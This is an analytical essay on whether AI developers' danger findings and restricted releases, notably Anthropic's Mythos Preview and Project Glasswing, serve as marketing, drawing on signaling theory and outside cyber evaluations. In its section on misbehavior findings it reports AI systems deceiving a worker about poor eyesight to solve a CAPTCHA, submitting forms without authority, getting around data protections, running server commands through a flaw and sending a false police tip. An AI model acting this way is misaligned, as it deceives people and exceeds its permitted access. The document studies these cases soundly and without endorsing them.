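Restricted release is a poor signal of a model's strength because it costs a strong developer more than an ordinary one. Suppose a developer gains 100 if buyers believe its model is exceptional. Holding the model back costs a strong developer 40 in lost sales, because many people would have bought it, but costs an ordinary developer only 10. If buyers take the withholding as proof of strength, the strong developer comes out 60 ahead and the ordinary one 90 ahead, so both will withhold their models and buyers will learn nothing from it.

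A longer delay makes matters worse. If costs grow in proportion to time, a delay two and a half times as long costs the strong developer 100, which wipes out its gain, but costs the ordinary developer only 25. A delay would have to be ten times as long to discourage the ordinary developer. Between those two lengths, only ordinary developers, which have nothing special to withhold, have any reason to wait.

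A strong developer might instead lose less than an ordinary one from delaying general release if it sold the restricted model to a few customers at a high price. A long enough delay would then let outsiders tell the two apart. But the strong developer would be giving up very little, and the evidence of its strength would come mostly from customers who had tried the model and kept paying. *Signaling to Experts* adds roughly this kind of buyer to Spence's model, with firms that differ in how well they can assess a worker for themselves. A bank with good security engineers has less need to infer anything from a developer's sacrifice than an investor who has never used the model.

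### The effect of outside checks

Now suppose that outsiders sometimes find out when a warning is false, and that exposure costs the developer 200 in lost trust, canceled contracts and lawsuits. The ordinary developer still gains 100 if buyers believe it, and still pays 10 to withhold the model. With a chance of exposure *p*, its expected return is

100 − 10 − 200*p*

The gain from imitation reaches zero when *p* is 45 percent and is negative above that. The strong developer has told the truth, so it keeps its 60 if the check is accurate.

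The 10 that the ordinary developer gives up by withholding its model has very little effect on this result. If the developer warned without withholding anything, it would stop imitating once the chance of exposure passed 50 percent, and withholding lowers that threshold only to 45 percent. The calculation assumes that a developer keeps the 100 it gained before it was caught. If exposure takes that away too, the threshold drops to 30 percent.

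Checks also have to be accurate. A strong developer that expects testers to wrongly discredit it more than 30 percent of the time would do better to stay quiet, because its expected loss would exceed its gain of 60. Testers could easily be wrong that often if they had too little time with a model to find out what it can do.

Withholding a model can make a false warning less risky for the developer, because thousands of users would soon find out whether a model on general sale can do what the developer described. Suppose that a false warning has a 60 percent chance of being exposed under general release and a 20 percent chance under restricted release. An ordinary developer that issues one can expect to lose 20 if it sells the model to everyone, but to gain 50 if it restricts the model to chosen partners. A restricted release is therefore most convincing when the developer also lets independent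 testers examine the model, as Anthropic did with the UK AI Security Institute for Mythos Preview.

So outside checks do much more than sacrifice to make a warning informative about capability. They work better for some dangers than for others. Other groups can test whether an exploit runs and try to repeat the result. Outsiders could also check the 2019 claims about GPT-2, because OpenAI published samples and five groups had replicated the full model within about six months. Uplift in biology is much harder to check. Anthropic's own chemistry raters disagreed so widely over Mythos 5.1 that an outsider would have trouble proving the company wrong. An outside review also helps only if it covers the claim in question. METR's review of Opus 5.5 did not cover Anthropic's danger thresholds, so it could not have exposed a mistake there. Companies caught making false statements to investors also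 face legal liability.

### What silence conveys

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, either because the buyer can see a demonstration or because truth-in-advertising laws forbid false claims. If the salesman can disclose information at no cost and the buyer can tell when he is leaving something out, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

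Suppose ten products are graded from 1 to 10, one at each grade. The seller of the 10 has every reason to reveal the grade. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller of the 9 reveals that grade too, and so on down the scale. Only the seller of the 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers can work out that grade from the silence.

Danger findings are unusual in that readers disagree about which results are unfavorable. If a developer published no cyber results, a security buyer might suspect that the model was weak at finding flaws, while a regulator might suspect that it was dangerously good. Both suspicions give the developer a reason to publish, so it could release a frightening result even if it expected no advertising benefit.

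But readers often don't know which tests a developer ran. A company that reports nothing about a danger may have disliked the result or may never have tested for it. Buyers can't tell which, so they can't assume that an unreported result was bad, and the company is no longer forced to disclose it and can publish only the findings that suit it. This is one way the fourth premise of the criti-hype argument, that expected gains influence which results developers publish, could be true even if every published number were accurate. Requiring developers to report on a fixed list of dangers would leave less room for this kind of selection.

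### What sacrifice shows about caution

Giving up sales can be good evidence that a developer is careful, even though it is poor evidence that a model is strong. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 30 and holding a model back costs 40. A company that cares only about money loses 10 by waiting, so it releases the model. A company that also values preventing harm at 20 comes out 10 ahead by waiting, so it waits. This meets Spence's condition because waiting is, on balance, a smaller sacrifice for the careful company.

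Withholding a model is good evidence of caution only if the company gains little else from it. If withholding also convinces buyers that the model is exceptional, and that belief is worth more to the company than the sales it gives up, a careless company will withhold its model too. A sacrifice that gets little publicity is therefore better evidence of caution than a famous one. Critics who call restricted release a sales technique are in effect saying that the reward for appearing powerful is now large enough for companies to restrict release even if they don't care about the danger.

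### "Decoding Intentions" and the delay of the first Claude

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to an AI developer is *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, and defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. Some of these signals tie the sender's hands through public commitments. Others involve sunk costs incurred at the start, installment costs incurred later, or reducible costs that the sender can partly recover.

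These categories come from international relations, where a failure to send credible signals can lead to war, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out. CSET's definition is looser than Spence's in one respect. It requires only that the sender would suffer a loss, while Spence's model also requires the loss to be greater for a sender who lacks the quality being signaled.

One of the paper's examples was Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed, and by then OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

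CSET interpreted the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic had given up possible future revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes CSET's paper as saying that Anthropic "was showing its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. CSET considered the system card that OpenAI had published with GPT-4 a weaker signal of commitment to safety. The theory supports that comparison as a measure of caution, since a company sacrifices much less by publishing a document than by giving up a year's head start. But a system card with checkable results is more informative than a delay about what a model can do.

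Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so her praise of a rival looks like a statement against interest. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that the paper enraged Sam Altman and that he then lied to other board members to try to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. According to The Decoder, Altman called his own approach ham-fisted but denied being manipulative. Still, a board member's interests are not the same as the company's. Toner also worked at CSET, where criticizing a large AI company was part of a researcher's job, and she later said that she and three other directors had come to distrust Altman over several years.

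#### How much Anthropic gave up

In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race and that the delay had been "very commercially expensive". He thought the company had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, but that the world had perhaps gained a few months.

A signal's credibility depends on what the sender expected to give up, though, and Amodei was describing the sacrifice with hindsight. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular ChatGPT would be, so Anthropic may have expected to give up only modest revenue while it got useful research out of the model. Amodei also has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, since that supports his company's reputation for care.

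The timing favors CSET's interpretation. *Core views* described the delay in March 2023, the month Anthropic released Claude, so the delay is unlikely to have been mainly publicity aimed at customers. Investors might have heard about it earlier in private. The episode seems to be moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders were worried about a race in 2022.

The decision to hold back the first Claude is much weaker evidence of how good it was. A company with a mediocre chatbot would have lost little by keeping it in the laboratory, and could later have described this as restraint. Anthropic's statement that the gap had become "smaller" also implies that Claude had been well ahead of anything the public could use. That is a boast inside an explanation of the company's caution, and in 2022 few people outside the company could test it. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see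 how powerful such models were, but customers could not. By the time customers could try Claude, ChatGPT was already out, and they could no longer measure the size of the earlier lead.

#### Other reasons for the same behavior

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A delay that outsiders interpret as restraint may have had an ordinary business reason.

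Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 essay in a technology business newsletter, argues that most of Anthropic's actions can be understood without appealing to safety, and that its justifications set it apart. The essay describes a pessimistic case in which AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars on models that cheaper open ones copy soon after release. If that is right, withholding a model from the public also protects it from copying, so the company gives up less than it appears to and its sacrifice is weaker evidence of caution. This reasoning fits the restricted releases of 2026 better than the first Claude, which Anthropic withheld before the chatbot market had taken off.

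Promises about future conduct raise a different problem, because a company can change them. After Anthropic amended a core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In CSET's terms, a public commitment ties a company's hands only if the company would lose a lot by breaking it. If Anthropic could revise the principle and lose few customers, the original promise was weaker evidence of commitment than it had seemed. By contrast, no later change of policy can recover the revenue lost in 2022.

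### A 2026 model of when to release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model a decision much like the one over Mythos Preview. A developer has a new model that could help both defenders and attackers find software flaws. The developer can release it to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or keep it from both. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backward from the patch once it is out.

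In this race, upgrading the model both sides share from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves defenders' losses nearly the same. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first lowers the frequency to 0.26 and cuts their losses by more than a quarter. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four model upgrades, using 150 random variations of the capability estimates for each, and early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the variations. When there were two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

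None of this tests whether withholding a model makes it look powerful. The game has no customers or investors, and nobody in it infers anything about the model from the developer's decision. But it does show that a developer can have a reason other than publicity to restrict a release. A developer that cared about defenders and not about its own image would often restrict the release too, so restricted release alone can't show a marketing motive.

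The model also fits the conclusion about caution, but only because of what it assumes. The developer counts harm to defenders in full and loses a fixed amount for each week of delay. If it didn't care about defenders, it would only lose by waiting, so it would release its AI model immediately. Within the game, a delay therefore does show concern for others. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real company might give more weight to its own losses and wait less time than would be best for society.

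They could not find public data on what a delay costs, so they tried a range of values and used one near the low end for their main results. Their cost per week is the same for every model, whereas in the invented example above the strong developer loses more. Even with equal costs, withholding would not prove strength, because if both developers lost 40, both would still come out 60 ahead.

A long delay is not a reliable sign of a big advance, even if buyers trust the developer to be careful. When Landolt and colleagues varied only the size of the improvement over the previous model, a larger improvement did call for a longer head start. But when they compared actual models with one flaw to fix, the typical best head start was 12 weeks for Mythos Preview and 25 weeks for OpenAI's much weaker o4-mini, probably because both sides work more slowly with weaker models, so the race takes longer.

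The capability estimates are uncertain. They came from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, who judged each model from benchmark results and its developer's own system card. A developer that exaggerated in its system card could have influenced the estimates and therefore the length of the recommended delay.

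## When the dangerous skill is also the product

A danger finding can win customers only if some of them have a use for the dangerous skill. This second premise of the criti-hype argument is much more plausible for some findings than for others. Most of the skills that developers test are dual use, meaning they serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, but the legitimate market ranges from very large to almost nonexistent. Nearly every big company needs to find flaws in its own software, but few need help with biological viruses, and hardly any want a model that ignores its instructions.

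### Cyber, biology and misbehavior

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for a flaw that nobody has noticed, as in the race that Landolt and colleagues modeled. The exploit that an attacker writes next is also useful to a defender, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software. The model's skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made it better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

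A model can still help a bank's security team before it is very dangerous. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit on its own. A developer that wanted to advertise only the defensive skill could publish a count of repairs. But a computer can grade an exploit more easily than a repair, and a count of exploits is more striking.

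In biology, dangerous skills overlap less with legitimate work. Mythos 5.1 outscored human experts on virology questions, which might have interested a vaccine laboratory with an experiment that kept failing. In another test, the model designed DNA to get past suppliers' screening, a skill with hardly any honest buyers except the people who run the screening. Most companies that buy AI models have no laboratory. For them, a biology finding is at best indirect evidence that the model is clever, and the safeguards that come with it may block some of their harmless questions.

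When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it said in the system card that it was keeping the model off general sale largely because of the model's cyber skills. It judged the risk that the model would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon to be very low but not negligible, and it thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. The terms of access limited partners to cybersecurity work, so none of them could buy the model's skill in biology.

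A misbehavior finding can make a model look capable too, because breaking a rule takes some initiative. The best-known example comes from the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. During a test, GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that such stories may be better advertising than money can buy. According to the essay, OpenAI's account left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. That help makes the story much weaker evidence of autonomy, so its promotional effect depended partly on the omission, whereas a count of working exploits impresses buyers even when nothing is left out.

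Most misbehavior is more embarrassing than that. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a token or fee that protected some data, or used a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The next day, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) led with the false tip and added that the models had filed visa forms during tests. A company considering Claude for its paperwork would learn that the model can fill in forms but sometimes submits them when it should not. Stan also reports that the White House now requires such disclosures, so we can infer little from the publication about whether Anthropic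 expected to gain from it.

Cyber findings are by far the most useful for winning customers, followed by biology findings and then misbehavior findings. Most buyers are indifferent to biology findings, and misbehavior findings give them a reason to delay buying. The order might be different for investors or the general public, since people retell a story about a scheming model more readily than a score on virology questions. This ranking is a judgment based on who has a use for each skill, and an experiment that showed buyers all three kinds of finding could overturn it.

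### The announcement of April 7, 2026

Critics cite the Mythos Preview finding more often than any other cyber finding. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

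Instead, Anthropic gave a group of organizations access to the model for defensive work. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

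The same page that warned of severe consequences also listed prices. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic wrote that the capabilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them "invaluable" for finding and fixing flaws. Its three examples would interest anyone who manages a security team. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

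Carlini and colleagues added details that a buyer could use. A thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the old flaw. They also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. This is as much a claim that the product is easy to use as a warning about what novices could do.

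The system card also mixed warnings with a display of the model's abilities. It was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on general sale. It has a long chapter on general abilities and a new one, called "Impressions", with outputs that staff had found striking or amusing. It also includes less flattering material. Although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model by nearly every measure, it worried more about the model's rare lapses because the model was so skilled. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the restriction was Anthropic's choice. Caution, publicity or a shortage of computing power could each explain it.

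### Khlaaf's objection

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check the central claim in April. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and Anthropic did not want to describe the others while attackers could still use them. For some of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing the flaw afterwards, but readers cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or how serious it is.

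Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on safety at OpenAI before joining the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. A false positive is a report of a flaw in code that is actually sound. The institute lists these comments, which The Observer published on April 12. In The Guardian the same day, Khlaaf called the announcement strategic, meant to show that Anthropic was "open for business", and said that the restricted release kept independent experts from evaluating the company's claims.

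False positives matter because somebody has to check every report. A tool that finds 100 real flaws saves its users a great deal of work if it sends 110 reports, but may take up more time than it saves if it sends 2,000. The missing comparison with older tools matters too. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview mainly against its own earlier models, and the FFmpeg example shows only that older tools missed one flaw, not how many flaws a security team could have found by spending the same money on those tools.

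Anthropic reported that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them, and were within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the remaining reports, the total would include more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, compared the announcement to a highlight reel. It called the 89 percent figure impressive but incomplete, because the public still did not know how often the model flagged sound code.

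The 198 reports were probably also better than the model's typical output, because a second run of the model had checked whether each flaw was real and interesting before any person saw the report. Anthropic then sent the most severe ones to the contractors. But Schneier and Lie thought the company was trying to act responsibly, and did not accuse it of a stunt. They took its decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness.

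### What outside testers measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published within days by the UK AI Security Institute, partly answers Khlaaf's complaint about independent experts. The institute is a government body that has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. In its tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which require a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

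The institute also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, after getting stuck on that system's ordinary office computers. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

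These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring a goal against the world's worst goalkeeper. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes him along with Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who called the announcement a PR success and said that many cybersecurity professors had expected about this much progress. Neither denied that the model was a significant advance.

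A buyer also wants to know how the model compares with others. The scores come from tests by Anthropic itself, the UK institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and academic researchers. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* gives the CyberGym scores, and Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) collects the last two comparisons.

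| Test | Who ran it | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in an old Firefox version, several hundred attempts | Anthropic | 181 | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 |
| CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws | Anthropic | 83.1% | Claude Opus 4.6: 66.6% |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | AI Security Institute | 22 | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 |
| ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits | CAISI | 57.2 | GPT-5.5: 40.7; Claude Opus 4.8: 38.1; GLM-5.2: 21.4 |
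| Working exploits for 898 real flaws | Academic researchers | 157 | GPT-5.5: 120 |

Mythos Preview came first on every test, including those that Anthropic did not design, but the size of its lead varies greatly. On the Firefox test it wrote 90 times as many exploits as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. That ratio is so large mainly because Opus 4.6 wrote almost none, and any improvement on so low a baseline looks large. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest rival, reached about three quarters of Mythos Preview's total on the 898 flaws and about 70 percent of its ExploitBench score. The Firefox comparison suits advertising, but the comparisons with GPT-5.5 are more useful to a security department choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

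These results rule out the most dismissive view of the model. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggested that some early independent tests made it look like a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Such tuning would not explain its lead on the UK institute's simulation or on the 898 flaws. Marcus's more limited objections, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, have held up better. He pointed out that Anthropic had turned off a layer of the browser's protection in the Firefox test, which made the result a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones, which is a fair description of its lead over GPT-5.5 but not over Opus 4.6.

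Marcus's third objection was that models anyone can download could already do much of the same work. It rests on a test by AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security tools. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AISLE gave eight other models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had made public. All eight identified one of the flaws. Only one model fully recovered the other, the old flaw in OpenBSD, and a second got partial credit. The post also reports that AISLE later rediscovered the first flaw with cheap models, using software that narrowed the search for them.

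Recognizing a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so the test does not show that cheaper models are as capable as Mythos Preview. But it weakens the impression that only Anthropic could have found these flaws. A customer with good engineers might get some of the benefit by building the search software and renting a cheaper model.

### How many of the flaws were real

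Anthropic later published an update on its findings, and Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger and critic of the company, did the most to explain the numbers in it. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws and had itself rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6 percent of those were real.

That means people had confirmed about 1,590 flaws. If the same rate held for all 6,202, about 5,600 would be real, and the original claim of "thousands" would be correct. Ottenheimer objects that the rate exists only because people checked the reports, and that they had covered just 8 percent of the total. The extrapolation also assumes that the checked reports resembled the others, which is doubtful if Anthropic kept sending the most promising ones to reviewers first. And a real flaw may be less serious than the model rated it. Still, the update supplied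 much of what Khlaaf had asked for on false positives, showing that about one in ten checked reports was wrong.

Results elsewhere varied widely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received a report from someone with access to Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs*, a post on Ottenheimer's site, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, described almost no false positives among 271 flaws. Five findings are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. But a team without Anthropic's paid reviewers would have had to discover for itself that four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities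 were not vulnerabilities.

None of these figures compares Mythos Preview with conventional security tools on the same code, so that half of Khlaaf's objection remains unanswered. Her point about access for ordinary researchers is also unanswered, because the government testers measured how well the model attacks but not how many false reports it gives defenders.

### Whether the model helped the companies that had it

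Success in a simulated attack suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model could help defenders. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, looked for evidence of such help in public records. When a company discloses a software flaw, the flaw normally gets an identifying number in an international list, with a date, a severity score and often the finder's name. Mosk assembled 177,104 such disclosures from January 2024 to October 2026.

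He compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese ones. The 13 are the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so none of the comparison group could get Mythos Preview, even after Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations on June 2. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with access. Anything that raised disclosures by the same proportion everywhere then cancels out. For each company and month, Mosk fitted the equation

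log(1 + *N*) = company's usual level + month's general level + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws disclosed, and access is 1 for a Glasswing company once it has the model and 0 otherwise. He estimated *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese companies. A typical Glasswing company had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more.

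The number of flaws with a high potential for damage rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, rose about as much as those that make a program crash. The companies' own security teams each went from about 4 credited finds a month to 32. When Mosk tested a false launch date a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the model caused it.

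He also compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large non-Chinese companies, which are more natural peers. The increase relative to these peers was only about 40 percent, and less certain. But this comparison had to stop in May, because the peers might have gained access after that. In those first two months, the effect relative to the Chinese companies was also much smaller than it later became.

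A more serious problem is that the companies' own teams account for only about a third of the total rise in reported flaws. Reports from outside the Glasswing companies roughly tripled, even though independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Anthropic or other partners may have sent some of these reports, but the increase is also what one would expect if public AI tools were helping newcomers search well-known American software. The companies also had up to $100 million of free usage and probably gave security more attention after the publicity. The 120 percent is therefore best read as the effect of being in Project Glasswing, of which the model's skill was an important part.

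Researchers who hunt flaws for rewards seem to have noticed that skill. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Researchers lose the reward when someone else finds a flaw first, so their move suggests the companies had become harder to beat at finding flaws.

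The study gives a second check on the claim of thousands of flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Mosk estimates about 470 additional public disclosures a month across the 13 companies, or some 2,800 in half a year, counting all levels of severity. The public record therefore supports "thousands" of flaws, but not yet 10,000 serious ones. The rest may be awaiting repair, or may include mistakes and duplicates. Companies did not take longer to fix flaws reported by outsiders, but Mosk's data cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed.

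#### The danger itself

Anthropic's warning that the consequences could be severe is the hardest claim to test. Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing companies' vulnerabilities within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies, at least partly because the total number of vulnerabilities had grown. The number exploited did not change relative to the Glasswing companies' non-Chinese peers. So the program does not seem to have helped attackers, but it has not visibly reduced the number of successful attacks either.

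Mosk's data can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, because the attackers in the data did not have it. The summer could have been calm because the restriction averted a danger or because Anthropic had overstated it. The prediction that similar abilities would spread has more support, so a developer that advertises through such a finding can't expect to stay ahead for long. GPT-5.5 came fairly close on the outside tests, and in a later comparison that Mosk cites, the UK institute put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks.

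#### What the partners were buying

For cyber skills, the second premise looks sound. Large companies had a use for the same ability that Anthropic called dangerous, and they found more flaws once they had it. Their early use doesn't show what they would pay, because Anthropic was covering much of the cost, but its later conduct suggests that it expected customers to pay. On October 6 Anthropic expanded a program in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with safeguards that block less of their work.

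It is less clear that the warning brought in the buyers. Anthropic said on April 7 that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, so they knew what it could do before the public announcement. If the announcement persuaded anyone to buy, it was more likely the organizations that applied afterwards, which had read about the model but could not try it.

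## Threat reports as marketing in the security industry and at AI developers

Customers have always found it hard to judge computer security products before buying them, because a defense that has stopped every attack looks much like one that nobody has attacked. Many security companies publish free reports about dangerous hackers, and researchers have studied how selling protection affects the warnings a company issues.

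### Fear, uncertainty and doubt

Critics call this way of selling "fear, uncertainty and doubt", or FUD. Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer whose own company competed with IBM, coined the phrase in the mid-1970s. He accused IBM's salespeople of instilling those feelings in customers who were considering his machines. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, recalls that the owners of the operating system DR-DOS later accused Microsoft of using FUD against it and of announcing products that were nowhere near ready. Microsoft paid an estimated $275 million to settle. In internal memos, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives had admitted that DR-DOS was better.

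Security companies make buyers afraid of criminals and foreign spies, whereas IBM's salespeople made them afraid of a competitor's product. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI developers now spread fear about their own products so that the public will trust nobody else to build or even regulate them. His examples include GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. But he infers this motive from the pattern of announcements and has no evidence like Microsoft's memos.

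### What a company gets from free research

A typical threat report describes how a group of hackers broke into its victims' systems, then points to products that would help defend against the group. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, explains that security companies use these free reports to advertise more detailed reports for subscribers and much more expensive custom protection. A company can't easily prove that its protection works, so it shows that its staff can analyze a sophisticated attack and leaves readers to conclude that the same people could protect a business.

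People in the security industry have openly acknowledged that threat reports serve as marketing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, wrote in 2015 that the intended result was a "PR-coup" that would bring in subscribers and win the industry's respect. JD Work, who has also written on the subject, considered most public reports to be marketing material, some of it meant for market analysts and prospective investors.

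So a frightening finding can raise readers' opinion of the company that publishes it, much as the first premise of the criti-hype argument requires. But readers credit a security company for the work of its analysts, not for the power of the malware they found. When an AI developer publishes a dangerous capability finding, it is describing a product it sells, so readers may come to admire the product itself.

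### Mandiant and the Chinese army

The most famous threat report is *APT1*, published in February 2013 by Mandiant, an American company that investigated computer break-ins. The report accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai, of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organizations since 2006. The hackers, whom Mandiant called APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat"), typically kept access to a victim's network for about a year, and in one case for four years and ten months. Mandiant had observed them logging into their own attack machines 1,905 times. In 97 percent of those sessions, they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese.

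Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators, such as web addresses the hackers used and digital fingerprints of their malware, so that other organizations could search their systems for the same intruders. Its paying customers already had the indicators, and it offered everyone else a free Mandiant program that worked with the list.

The report made Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, a national figure, according to Fortune's *Kevin Mandia why selling Mandiant made sense* (2014). About ten months after the report came out, FireEye, a newly listed security company, bought Mandiant. SecurityWeek put the price at 21.5 million shares and $106.5 million in cash, or roughly $1 billion. Primack (2014) reported in *Talking with Kevin Mandia, whose cyber-security company was just bought* that the sellers included two investment firms that had put in $70 million a little over two years earlier.

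The report may have raised the price, but the sequence of events doesn't show that it did. Mandiant's revenue had already grown 76 percent in 2012, to more than $100 million. David DeWalt, who ran FireEye, had chaired Mandiant's board, according to TradeArabia, so he didn't need a public report to learn what the company could do. Mandia told Fortune that the deal let Mandiant go public through FireEye's listing, expand globally right away and get the sales and marketing organization it lacked.

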